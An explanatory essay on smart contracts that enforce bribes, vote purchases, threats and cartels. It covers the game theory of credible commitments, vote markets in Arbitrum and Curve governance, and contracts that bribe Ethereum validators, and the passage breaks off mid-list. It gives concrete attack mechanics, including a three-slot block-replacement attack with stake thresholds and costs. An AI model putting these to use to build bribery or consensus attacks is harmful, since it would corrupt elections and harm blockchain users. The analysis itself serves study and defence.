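# Smart contracts that enforce bribery, vote-buying and other harmful commitments

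## Why bribes and threats usually fail, and what machine enforcement changes

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it by fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can rewrite it. Once a smart contract is on the blockchain, its author normally cannot change it, and two strangers can use it to make a deal without trusting each other or relying on a court. People use smart contracts for loans, currency exchange and fundraising. The contracts also suit bribes, vote purchases, price-fixing pacts and threats, which a lack of trust has always hindered, often to everyone else's benefit.

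Suppose a man offers a woman $50 to vote for a candidate for Congress she opposes. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 blog essay, gives three reasons why such a sale usually fails. The sale is a crime, a secret ballot lets her take the money and vote as she likes, and if payment comes after the vote, she has no guarantee that he will pay.

When a federal office is on the ballot, anyone who pays, offers to pay or accepts payment for voting risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both under the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title. A separate section of the U.S. Code (2010) also covers payment for not voting. The buyer also cannot sue a voter who breaks the deal. The voter may even report him where the state pays informers well, as Schaffer and Schedler point out in *What Is Vote Buying?* (2005).

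The secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how she voted. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called it "a device to rob the voter of his power to sell his vote". The secrecy has to be mandatory because, if she could choose to prove how she voted, a buyer could demand proof before paying her and a thug could demand it before leaving her alone.

Despite these obstacles, vote buying persists in many countries. Schaffer and Schedler collected methods buyers use to get around ballot secrecy, including carbon paper under the ballot in the Philippines and phone video from inside the booth in Italy. In another method, a voter casts a pre-marked ballot and brings out a blank one for the next voter. In early twentieth-century France, some buyers gave voters half a banknote before the election and the other half only if their candidate won. This removed most of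 the buyer's motive to cheat, since half a note was useless to him too, but he was paying for the result rather than for any one person's vote. Many of these methods need a local organisation with brokers who know the voters and can watch them, so buyers have lacked a cheap way to buy votes from strangers.

### Empty promises and credible ones

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out even when doing so no longer benefits the person who made it. Neither party to the vote sale can easily make one. Suppose, for example, that the vote is worth $80 to the buyer, and that the seller finds voting against her own view as bad as losing $20. Each cell lists the seller's gain first, then the buyer's.

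| | He pays $50 | He keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| She votes as agreed | 30, 30 | −20, 80 |
| She votes her own way | 50, −50 | 0, 0 |

She does better by voting her own way whether he pays (50 against 30) or not (0 against −20). A choice that is better whatever the other side does is called a dominant strategy, and his is to keep the money. These two strategies lead to the lower right-hand cell. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. So no sale takes place, although both would prefer the upper left-hand cell.

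The vote buyer and seller face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two people who miss a bargain that would suit them both. But their distrust of each other protects everyone else who has to live with the election result.

Now suppose she votes first, in public, and he then decides whether to pay. He already has her vote by then, so paying would only cost him $50. She can work this out in advance, so his promise does not affect her vote. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, backward induction. When everyone can see the earlier moves, it leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, which *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) defines as a set of strategies that is an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point onward, including points that nobody expects to reach.

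Suppose a man offers a voter no money but threatens to do her $100 of damage, at a cost to himself of $30, unless she publicly votes his way. If she believes him, she complies and he never has to act. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither could gain by changing plans alone. But if she defied him, he would already have lost the vote, and carrying out the threat would cost him $30 and gain him nothing. Subgame perfection rules out the threat because it requires each person's plan to be in their interest even at points the game never reaches. A voter who reasons this way ignores the threat.

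Schelling saw that the threatener still has a reason to bind himself beforehand, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and a threat is more likely to work when the punishment is more certain. A promise, by contrast, costs its maker money when it succeeds. In either case, the player commits by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of his own payoffs, so that breaking his word leaves him worse off than keeping it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat.

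More ordinary ways to make a commitment binding include a reputation, an enforceable contract, or a third person both sides trust to hold the stakes. But courts will not enforce a bribe, and someone reliable to hold the stakes for one is hard to find. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his captive and a captive who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. In his 1960 book, he thought it remarkable that there was "no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments" of this kind.

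### What each piece of machinery removes

Smart contracts come fairly close to making commitments binding when money can back them. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) describe how a player deposits funds in a contract and fixes in code how it will use them in response to what others do. The commitment is then as strong as the network's cryptographic security. Money held this way is in escrow, meaning that its owner has put it out of reach and cannot withhold a promised payment.

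Escrow stops the buyer from taking the vote without paying. He locks the $50 in a contract that pays the seller on proof of the agreed vote and otherwise refunds him. This removes the two cells of the table in which one party cheats the other. She now gets 30 if she sells and 0 if she doesn't, so she sells. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model every contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves from the game. The vote sale is now a fair exchange, meaning that the bribee, who performs the act, gets the money if and only if the briber gets the act.

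A threatener can also use a smart contract to lock up the cost of the punishment in advance, so that he has no decision left to make if the target defies him. The target can check that he has done so because the contents of smart contracts are public on most blockchains (Landis and Schwartzbach 2023, *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*).

However, escrow is useless to a vote buyer without proof of the vote, which many blockchain votes provide and a paper ballot in a sealed box does not. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its treasury and rules in smart contracts, which members change by voting. Voting is usually token-weighted, meaning members get one vote for each token (a unit of the group's own currency) they hold. Where the ledger records votes openly, a buyer can check how a member voted, which removes the second reason for failure.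 A contract can also hold a member's tokens during the poll, cast the vote and then return the tokens. Hacking Distributed published a working contract of this kind in 2018.

Blockchains also rely on votes to operate, and a briber may want to buy those votes too. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators lock up coins and vote on which blocks of transactions count.

For acts that leave no trace on the ledger, a contract needs an oracle, a service that reports facts from outside the blockchain. An oracle can give a vote buyer the confirmation he otherwise lacks, for instance by reading a published list of how each person voted. But it also brings back some of the trust that the contract had made unnecessary, because whoever controls the report controls who gets paid. The deal must also depend on something that an outsider can observe and describe exactly. This is less of a handicap than it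 sounds, since Schelling gave much the same advice to people who make threats without any machinery. He advised them to tie the threat to visible acts and leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out.

Secure hardware works on the seller's own device. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose owner can neither read nor alter what runs inside. Remote attestation is a signed proof from the enclave that it is running a particular program. Hacking Distributed applies both to a wallet, the software that holds a user's keys and signs on her behalf. The seller proves that her wallet will cast the agreed vote and never a contrary one, and the buyer proves that his program will pay. He doesn't need to inspect her vote afterwards because he has already checked the software that will cast it. This is a problem even for cryptographic ballots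 that hide how each person voted. It also makes possible the dark DAO, a self-running cartel that buys votes while concealing who has sold.

Criminal law is the obstacle to bribery that machine enforcement weakens least. A bribe paid through a program is still a bribe, and Hacking Distributed says only that pseudonyms and jurisdictional complications give some cover against prosecution. How much that cover matters will depend on the vote. The federal penalties for vote-buying in congressional elections apply only when a federal office is at stake, so they don't cover a vote inside a DAO, though other laws may.

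### Bribes, threats, collusion and ordinary contracts

A bribe pays somebody for an act that harms people who were relying on that person to act otherwise. A threat is a promise to harm someone unless they do something. Collusion is an agreement among some participants that harms others. An ordinary beneficial contract leaves its parties better off without harming anyone else. People often confuse these when they discuss what smart contracts can enforce, partly because the code can be identical.

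A program can hold a deposit and send it to one account if it receives proof of a stated event before a deadline, or to another account if it doesn't. If the event is "the roof passed inspection", the first account is the roofer's and the second is the homeowner's, the program is an ordinary contract. The same program becomes a bribe when the event is "this member voted yes" and the first account belongs to that member, and the bribe harms the other members of the DAO.

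To form a cartel, three sellers each lock a deposit. A seller gets its deposit back if its posted price has stayed above an agreed floor. Otherwise, the deposit goes to the other two. To threaten a shopkeeper, a person locks a deposit and gets it back if the shopkeeper pays $500 by Friday. Otherwise, the deposit goes to a rival shop to finance a price war.

*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the terms of an offer stay the same and only the person making it changes. The offer is binding and is made to a supplier of some harmful good: "Pay me a fee, or I will give you money whenever you keep production low." Without the offer, the supplier produces a lot, customers buy a lot, and the supplier earns 10. In the worked version, where the customers' side makes the offer, the fee is 3 and the payment for low production is 2.

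If the supplier declines, the extra 2 makes low production its dominant strategy. Customers respond by consuming little, and the supplier earns 4 from the market plus the 2, for a total of 6. Paying the fee leaves it with 7, so it pays, and the person who made the offer never has to hand over the 2. The promised gift works as a threat, but only because it is binding. If the supplier expected the other side to keep the 2, it would decline, carry on as before and earn 10.

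An outsider could make the offer on the same terms, and the supplier's payoffs would not change. Ramírez and colleagues interpret this case in two ways. In one, a government gives a maker of petrol cars a choice between paying a tax and taking a subsidy to switch to electric cars. In the other, a dominant firm extorts money from a smaller competitor.

The payoffs don't distinguish the two readings. A commitment is harmful if its maker gains by making a target or an outsider worse off than if no commitment had been possible. By that test both offers are harmful, because the supplier ends with 7 instead of the 10 it would have had. The case for the tax is that the supplier's output was already imposing costs on other people, which the supplier's own payoffs don't include. Calling a commitment harmful therefore identifies who loses and against what baseline, but leaves open whether the loss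 is justified.

Whether an offer is a bribe or a threat also depends on what would have happened without it. Schaffer and Schedler report that vote brokers in Peru and Mexico warned voters that they would lose access to social programmes if they behaved the wrong way. This deal offers nothing to people who would have had the benefit anyway. It is a threat to take the benefit away, even though a broker might call continued access a reward for a loyal vote.

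Cooperative commitments need the same scrutiny. Gudmundsson and Hougaard examine public-good games, in which each player's contribution helps everybody but returns less to the contributor than they put in, so the dominant strategy is to give as little as possible. They propose that each player commit to match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If everyone does so, full contribution becomes an equilibrium, because a single player who refuses to contribute brings all the others down to zero and gains nothing. Three sellers could adopt a similar rule, each committing to keep its price high as long as the other two do. The sellers would escape a dilemma in which each is tempted to undercut the others, but their customers would lose the lower prices that undercutting had given them.

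## Buying votes through open contracts

In their 2018 Hacking Distributed essay, Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels aimed a vote-buying contract at CarbonVote, a polling system for holders of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Holders voted yes by sending money to one address and no by sending it to another, and a website added up the balances of the accounts on each side. A later vote replaced an earlier one, and only the position at the close counted.

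The freedom to change a vote is awkward for a buyer. If he pays early, the seller can take the money and switch sides an hour before the close. The contract prevents this by taking charge of the coins:

1. Anyone who wants yes to win pays ether into a bribe pool. Several buyers can contribute without trusting one another.
2. A holder sends her ether to the contract, which gives her one receipt token, called VOTECOIN, for each ether.
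3. At the end of the poll, the contract votes yes with all the ether it holds.
4. After the poll, anyone who holds a VOTECOIN can exchange it for one ether.
5. The bribe pool pays sellers when they lock their coins, in instalments during the poll, or both.

Suppose the pool contains 20 ether and holders lock up 5,000. A holder who deposits 50 ether earns 0.2 and later gets the 50 back. The buyers have bought 5,000 votes for 20 ether, without owning the coins or risking a fall in their value.

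The seller bears that risk instead. If the price of ether falls by 10% while her coins are locked, she loses the equivalent of 5 ether, or 25 times her bribe. But she can immediately sell her receipts to someone who meant to hold ether anyway and doesn't care about the vote. If he pays 49.9 ether for the 50 receipts, she keeps half of her bribe and he earns the other half by waiting. The original 50 ether stays in the contract and still counts towards the yes vote after she sells. If the pool pays instalments to whoever holds the receipts, traders can also use the receipts to bet on whether the scheme will succeed.

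CarbonVote published a full list of votes, so a simpler contract could rely on an oracle and leave the coins with their owners. If voters can't change their votes, the buyer can safely pay as soon as he has proof of the vote.

Holders have reason to accept even a tiny bribe because a single vote rarely changes the result. Suppose a yes result would cost each holder $1,000, and a holder's vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. Selling her vote costs her one cent on average, so a $1 bribe more than covers her expected loss. If most holders sell, yes wins and each of them is $999 worse off. Daian and his co-authors thought that people who don't usually vote would be ideal sellers.

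A contract that buys votes openly has two weaknesses. Its payments go through a public ledger, so anyone can count the bought votes afterwards. It also runs on the platform whose vote it is corrupting, so the people who assemble blocks there can censor it by leaving out its transactions. Secure hardware can hide the purchases and keep them from being censored, but the vote markets that have opened since 2018 mostly work in public.

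### Renting votes on Arbitrum

Members of a DAO govern Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, by voting with a token called ARB. LobbyFi runs a market in their votes. Holders delegate to LobbyFi, letting it vote with their tokens while they keep the tokens themselves. They can withdraw this permission at any time.

LobbyFi pools the votes and sells the use of the whole block, one proposal at a time. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes two kinds of sale. One buyer can take the block at a fixed price, or people can bid for opposite sides in an auction, and the side with the larger total wins. If the bids fall short of a minimum, the block abstains but still counts towards the quorum, the turnout a proposal needs to be valid.

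Holders who use LobbyFi don't have to lock up their coins, so they don't need a receipt token. But holders and buyers have to trust LobbyFi as a middleman. Its staff set the prices and decide which votes to offer. They can refuse to sell votes on a proposal they consider harmful, in which case the block of votes goes against it by default.

The best-known sale was in spring 2025, when the DAO was choosing three members of a committee to oversee OpCo, its operating company. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, an account called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, roughly $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million votes, backed by tokens worth about $6.5 million. The buyer used them to support Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he hadn't asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

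A committee seat, including its bonus, was worth about 66 ether over a year, or nearly $100,000. The buyer had paid less than 8% of the seat's value and about 0.15% of the tokens' value. In another sale, a buyer got 20.1 million votes for 0.0652 ether, or less than $150.

The final tally, on the ballot page for Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* election, contradicts some reports that said or implied the purchase had worked. One of them, blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), said the purchase "helped secure a seat" for Schiarizzi. The last column below subtracts the bought votes, assuming all of them went to him.

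| Candidate | Votes, millions of ARB | Without the bought votes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | 54.59 |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | 50.21 |
| Frisson | 40.74 | 40.74 |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | 7.01 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | 12.30 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 | 7.41 |

Schiarizzi came fourth in a race for three seats. The purchase seems to have lifted him from sixth place, but he was still 14.4 million votes short of third. At the price hitmonlee.eth paid, that many more votes would have cost less than 4 ether. The limit was probably the supply of votes, since LobbyFi's activity on Arbitrum relied largely on a delegation of 18.9 million ARB.

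Although the purchase didn't win a seat, it helped to undo one of the DAO's election rules. Candidates in that election could give themselves no more than a third of their voting power. Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, proposed scrapping this limit in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*. It argued that a candidate could get around the limit by sending money to a new account and buying votes from there, which put candidates who followed the rule at a disadvantage. When the DAO next elected the committee, in July 2026, one candidate openly reported giving themselves half of their votes (*Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)*, 2026). The same candidate said the contest for the third seat could have gone either way, so a much smaller block of votes than the one sold in 2025 might have decided it.

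### A purchase that delegates saw in time

In autumn 2025 the governance security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council. Any nine of the council's twelve members can make emergency changes to the network's software. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm called the purchase a stress test and promised to resign if it won. The votes cost 1.4 ether. Blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth some $8.5 million.

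blockful lost. Entropy said that delegates, the people who vote on behalf of other holders, had used votes they were holding in reserve to push it out of the top six. The visibility that Daian and his co-authors had listed as a weakness for the buyer did protect the election here. But blockful had published its purchase within minutes, and one forum member pointed out that a real attacker might give no warning. Voters in Security Council elections also can't change their votes, so only those who had waited could respond. A purchase in the final minutes would leave almost no one able to.

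Entropy objected to the test, accusing blockful of turning a theoretical risk into a real one and then using that risk to argue for more research. blockful replied that it had warned the Arbitrum Foundation of the danger months earlier, and that the DAO had turned down its request for a grant.

A few weeks later, another Arbitrum body, the DAO's gaming investment arm AGV, proposed a rule for its 2026 council election that would allow vote-buying but check its effect. If a candidate won a seat only because of votes from a vote-buying platform, no matter who had bought them, the whole DAO would vote again on whether to confirm that candidate. The ballot text on Goverland, a site for DAO voting, included this condition. After the election, AGV (2025) announced reference checks and a handover as the next steps, but no confirmation vote. The rule depends on purchases being public, because otherwise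 nobody can tell whether they decided a seat. Someone could also buy votes in the confirmation ballot.

### Other markets, from Event Horizon to Curve

Event Horizon also pays token holders to delegate their votes, but it normally lets people who hold its voter passes direct those votes rather than selling them to the highest bidder. Each pass is worth one vote, and a majority of the pass holders who take part in a decision directs the whole block. DefiLlama put the return for delegating tokens at about 15%, funded by incentives from another network, Optimism. Each pass also works as an AI agent that can explain proposals or vote on the holder's behalf.

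In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent Event Horizon the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury for a year. By May 2025 this had made the pool the DAO's 19th largest delegate. L2BEAT, a research group that also votes in the DAO, said the scheme had not yet brought in the many new participants it had promised. L2BEAT asked members to choose whether to keep the delegation, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. Low turnout among pass holders also makes the votes easier to buy. If only 40 vote, 21 can direct all 7 million votes, so a briber needs to pay only those 21.

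The most established vote markets developed around Curve, an exchange that rewards people who deposit coins in its trading pools. Curve pays the rewards in newly issued tokens, and holders who lock up their tokens vote on how to divide the rewards among the pools. Convex holds a large share of these votes. People who lock Convex's own token decide every two weeks how to use its votes, according to a guide from Convex. A project that wants more deposits in its pool can pay those people to vote for that pool.

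They sell their votes mainly through a marketplace called Votium. In its notice for the vote of 12 February 2026, Convex pointed voters to Votium for "possible voting incentives" (reproduced in Alea Research, 2026). Blockworks' *Token Transparency* filing for the second half of 2026 lists Votium's operator among the people who jointly hold Convex's signing keys. DefiLlama puts deposits in Convex's contracts at about $383 million and counts Votium bribes as part of Convex's revenue. Stake DAO, which operates a rival market called Votemarket, says that Votemarket shows the total payments and average price per vote for each round.

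Votes probably fetch a more meaningful price here than in a committee election, where a candidate can receive 19.3 million votes, finish fourth and gain nothing, because each vote here directs a share of the rewards. Suppose Curve has $1 million of rewards to distribute in a round. A project that buys 1% of the votes directs $10,000 to its pool, and one that buys 2% directs $20,000. Competing projects can therefore bid the price up towards the value of the rewards.

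The Curve markets may still harm outsiders. If the rewards would otherwise have gone to the pools that earned Curve the most, sending them elsewhere costs Curve's other token holders money.

### How turnout and concentration affect the price

Many DAO votes go unused. In some DAOs, holders must register their tokens before they can vote with them. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 32 of the 36 that required registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, about 63% of tokens were in circulation and eligible, but holders had registered only 19%.

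A small group casts most of the votes that people do use. Lin William Cong and co-authors found that the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of votes. Earlier work cited by Pahari and colleagues found that an average of three voters controlled a majority of the votes cast at Compound, a lending service. A European Central Bank working paper also found heavy concentration at four large DAOs, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*.

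More recent figures come from Cardano, a blockchain whose coin holders can choose representatives to vote for them. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that by March 2026 holders had delegated only 15.7% of the coins in circulation to representatives. The ten largest representatives controlled 48.7% of the active voting power, and the top 50 controlled 84.8%.

Arbitrum has lost most of its small voters. Entropy compared elections with public votes to later ones that hid votes until voting closed, and found that the number of voters had fallen from 28,164 to 3,520. The number of large voters, those with at least 100,000 votes, went from 41 to 44. Entropy attributed the drop in total voters to a wider decline in participation rather than to the secrecy.

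Low turnout makes a rented block of votes more powerful. In February 2026 the DAO was considering a proposal to tie the quorum to the number of delegated votes, according to the *Roundup of Active/Upcoming Votes* (2026). The quorum for ordinary proposals would be 40% of delegated votes, with a minimum of 100 million and a maximum of 300 million. The block that hitmonlee.eth rented would cover almost a fifth of the minimum.

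Concentrated voting power can help or hurt a vote buyer. Small holders so rarely decide the outcome that they have little reason to refuse a payment. Large voters can defeat a bloc of bought votes if they notice it in time, as they did in the Security Council election. But a single large holder who prefers income to influence can also supply most of the votes for sale.

Low turnout doesn't make every vote cheaper, though. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, studied more than 230,000 DAO votes. To vote on a proposal, a person must hold tokens at a set moment called the record date. The researchers compared the cost of buying a voter's tokens just before the record date and just after it. The tokens carry the same financial rights before and after, so the difference is the price of the vote.

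They used exchanges that set prices by a fixed formula. If a pool holds *x* tokens and *y* ether, buying *q* tokens costs *yq*/(*x* − *q*) ether. Suppose a pool has 10,000 tokens and 100 ether just before the record date. Buying 1,000 tokens costs 100 × 1,000 / 9,000, or about 11.11 ether. If trading after the record date leaves the pool with 10,100 tokens and 99.01 ether, the same purchase costs about 10.88 ether. The right to vote with 1,000 tokens is therefore worth the difference, about 0.23 ether.

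Voters who opposed the status quo paid 14% more for voting rights than those who supported it. When expected turnout was 10% higher, voters would pay 16% less on average, because each vote was less likely to be pivotal. So in a DAO with low turnout, a buyer needs fewer votes to win, but each one is worth more. The buyer may still get them cheaply, because someone who wasn't going to vote gives up very little by selling.

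### The case for open vote markets

Supporters say these markets put a price on influence, pay holders for votes that would otherwise go unused and make hidden deals public. As blockful pointed out, candidates already trade favours for votes and vote for themselves. LobbyFi described Arbitrum's existing system to CryptoSlate as a "7-party plutocracy". It said it announces which votes are for sale and at what price, and gives others time to respond. In its forum thread, LobbyFi also promised to post how it had voted, with a link to the purchase. A ban might push buyers towards private deals that nobody could check.

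The argument from visibility is the strongest of these, but publicity helps only if people can act on it before the vote closes. Everyone could examine the 2025 committee purchase afterwards, and delegates stopped blockful because they knew about its purchase in time.

The argument from price is much weaker when a vote has one winner and many losers. LobbyFi told DefiLlama that when a proposal has a clear beneficiary, it generally charges 1% of the expected gain. This price doesn't depend on how much everyone else would lose. Suppose a proposal would move $1 million from a DAO's treasury to one company, at a cost of $100 to each of 10,000 members. LobbyFi's usual price would be $10,000. The members could outbid the company in an auction if they acted together, but each would rather let the others pay. An auction therefore favours a single large beneficiary, even when the members' combined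 losses are just as large.

Renting votes also removes a restraint on misuse. Someone who buys tokens to vote loses money if the decision damages the DAO and the token price falls, but someone who rents the votes doesn't. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of major DAOs published in *Management Science*, found that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so when tokens are hard to sell or their holders have long-term incentives. Neither condition applies to someone who rents votes for one proposal.

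The argument that markets make governance less concentrated depends on who buys the votes. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) argues that successful bribery reduces decentralization because the buyer then controls a larger share of the votes, even if the voting tokens never change hands. The paper adds that vote buying is increasingly legal in shareholder votes and may well be legal in DAOs.

LobbyFi refuses to sell votes on proposals it considers dangerous, which gives members some protection. But this protection depends on the company's policy, and holders can move their votes whenever they like. A less restrictive competitor could accept more buyers and offer holders a higher return.

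## What a contract can check: bribing validators and paying for crimes

A contract can buy a vote in a DAO because the ledger records how each member voted. It can bribe validators in a similar way because they sign every vote they cast on a block. The contract can check the signature against the validator's public key and pay the validator in the same transaction.

Escrow lets a briber make a credible promise to pay later. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026), which models validators who accept bribes, assumes that the briber pays first and that a validator who takes the money keeps the bargain. Validators in the model ignore any promise of later payment.

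Most crimes produce no digital signature that a contract can check. A contract that pays for vandalism, for example, has to rely on someone to report that the vandalism happened.

### Buying votes for a rival block

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one validator proposes a block, and a committee of about 1/32 of all validators votes for the block it sees at the end of the chain. If the chain splits, the branch with more votes wins. A new block that arrives on time also gets a temporary bonus worth 40% of a committee's votes.

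In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built and tested three contracts that bribe Ethereum validators. One of these, PayToAttest, lets a briber who owns less than half of the stake remove a block that someone else has just published. Whoever proposes a block chooses its transactions and their order, and can profit from that choice, so a briber may want to replace the block and take the profit himself.

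The attack takes three slots:

1. An honest validator proposes a block. The briber pays committee members to vote for the previous block instead.
2. The briber proposes a rival block on top of that previous block and pays the next committee to vote for it. Honest members keep voting for the honest block.
3. The briber proposes another block on his own branch and collects the bonus. If his branch is now the heavier one, the honest validators switch to it.

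Let α be the briber's share of all stake, and β the fraction of the remaining stake whose owners take bribes. Honest validators then hold (1−α)(1−β) of the stake. Their branch gets their votes in two slots. The briber's branch gets one slot of his own votes and the bribed ones, plus the bonus, so he wins if

2(1−α)(1−β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1−α)β

If the briber owns 20% of the stake, the left side becomes 1.6 − 1.6β and the right side 0.6 + 0.8β, so β must be at least 1/2.4, or about 0.42. At 0.42 the briber's branch outweighs the honest branch by 0.936 to 0.928, but at 0.41 it loses.

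Since the honest and dishonest shares add up to 1, this condition is met whenever the briber and the validators he has bribed together hold at least 53.3% of the stake. To win, he also has to propose two blocks in a row, immediately after someone else's block. Ethereum picks proposers at random in proportion to stake, so a briber with little stake waits longer for his chance.

| Briber's share of stake | Fraction of other stake that must take bribes | Average wait for the right run of slots |
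|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 34 hours |
| 10% | 48% | 22 minutes |
| 20% | 42% | 6 minutes |
| 30% | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 40% | 22% | 2 minutes |

The attack therefore still needs a majority, but the briber can get most of it by paying small bribes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculated that the bribes total less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334, in every case where the attack works. Split among 10,000 validators, $334 would be about three cents each. Validators had staked about $115 billion at the time.

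A bribe this small can work because it only has to exceed the reward for a single vote. The validator's actual loss is even smaller, because backing the wrong block in a short split still earns about 74% of the full reward. Ethereum also doesn't slash validators (confiscate some or all of their stake) for voting for an older block.

Checking the votes is also cheap, because of a May 2025 upgrade meant to make the network more efficient. Validators who vote for the same block now all sign the same message, so anyone can merge thousands of their signatures into one, which a contract can verify in a single step. When the messages differed, a contract could verify fewer than 275 signed messages in one block. In the tests, claiming a bribe cost about $1.52 in fees.

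The $334 buys only the removal of one recent block, so the contrast with $115 billion is less alarming than it looks. That sum doesn't buy lasting control of the ledger or the reversal of payments that the network has finalized. Finalization normally takes about 13 minutes.

It is also unclear how often the attack would be profitable. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues say that the profit available in a typical block is well above the cost of the bribes. But *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a proposer who displaced one block would gain an extra 0.071 ETH on average. By that estimate, a briber who spent the full 0.09 ETH on an average block would lose money and would do better to wait for an unusually valuable one.

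### Paying validators to leave

The PayToExit contract pays validators to give up their role. To collect, a validator proves that it belonged to the validator set and signs an exit message. A briber might use the contract to gain a larger share of the remaining stake, to disrupt Ethereum, or to attract the departing validators' money to a lending or trading service he runs.

Ethereum pays each validator more when there are fewer of them, so the last one to leave gives up the most. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues set the bribe at 9.23 ETH, high enough to persuade that last validator. They counted nine years of rewards and discounted them by 8% a year, which makes the total worth about 6.25 times one year's reward. The bribe therefore implies that a validator who stayed would earn about 1.48 ETH a year.

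A validator who planned to stay indefinitely would count about twice as much in lost rewards, or 18.5 ETH. But the calculation treats the whole reward as lost, even though a validator who leaves gets its 32 ETH back and can invest it elsewhere. Some might therefore leave for much less than 9.23 ETH.

In their example, Lido, the largest staking group, wants to raise its share from 23.9% to 33%, where it could threaten Ethereum's ability to keep confirming transactions. For that to happen, 317,982 validators would have to leave, more than a quarter of the total at the time. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues call the bribe for each validator accessible to a motivated attacker, but the total would be about 2.9 million ETH, or $13 billion at the price they used. The extra staking rewards wouldn't cover this, so the briber would also need an outside profit of more than 250,000 ETH a year. A contract that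 started with a low offer and raised it as validators left would cost less, because the first to leave would accept less.

PayToExit also has a loophole, because a validator can leave, take the bribe, move the withdrawn stake to a new address and join again. The contract can confirm that a validator left but not that its owner stayed away. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying the bribe in instalments for as long as the stake stays at the address it was withdrawn to, but they haven't built this version.

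A flat payment per validator also suits Ethereum less well than it used to. In the model, every validator stakes 32 ETH, which was once the most that counted. The limit is now 2,048 ETH for a new type of validator, and according to *When Staking Rewards Compound* (2026), a quarter of all staked ether has moved to this type. Buying out one validator could therefore remove anywhere from 32 to 2,048 ETH of stake.

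### Selling influence over the random number

Ethereum chooses its proposers with a shared random number called RANDAO. Each block mixes a value into this number. The proposer can't choose the value, because its secret key determines it, but can keep the value out by withholding the block. Someone who controls the last *k* slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2^*k* random numbers. With the last three slots, for instance, a proposer can calculate eight possible results and pick the one that gives it the most slots later.

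The proposer can also sell the choice. In the PayToBias contract, the proposer reveals its values early, and other validators bid for the result they prefer. The proposer then collects the bids on whichever result it produces. The working version auctions only the final slot of an epoch, so bidders pay for the block to appear or not. Blocks carry timestamps, and a gap of more than 12 seconds between two neighbouring blocks proves that a slot was skipped. The gap doesn't show whether the skip was deliberate or caused by a broken computer, but the bidder gets the same result either way.

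Skipping a block costs the proposer that block's reward. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, show that the net loss can be smaller, because the next proposer, who may be the same person, can take any profitable trade that is still available. They found that this rollover makes manipulation more tempting, as does any profit that depends on controlling several blocks in a row. But they describe these multi-block profits as weak at present, and skipped slots are so rare on Ethereum that there is little data on how much value rolls over.

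### Earlier contracts for bribing miners

Bribery contracts are older than proof of stake on Ethereum. Bitcoin relies on miners, who compete to add blocks by spending computing power, and Ethereum did too until 2022. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) credits Joseph Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed account of bribing miners, in 2016. A briber can rent the miners' power for as long as his attack lasts instead of buying a majority of the machines.

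Two years later Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn designed three contracts that removed much of the trust from this arrangement. Bentham's Gaze's *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (2018) summarises them:

- CensorshipCon pays miners to help a briber control which transactions get through. Ethereum then paid a partial reward for valid blocks that lost the race to join the chain, and the scheme used these rewards to cover part of the bribe. The briber needed at least 25% of the network's computing power himself.
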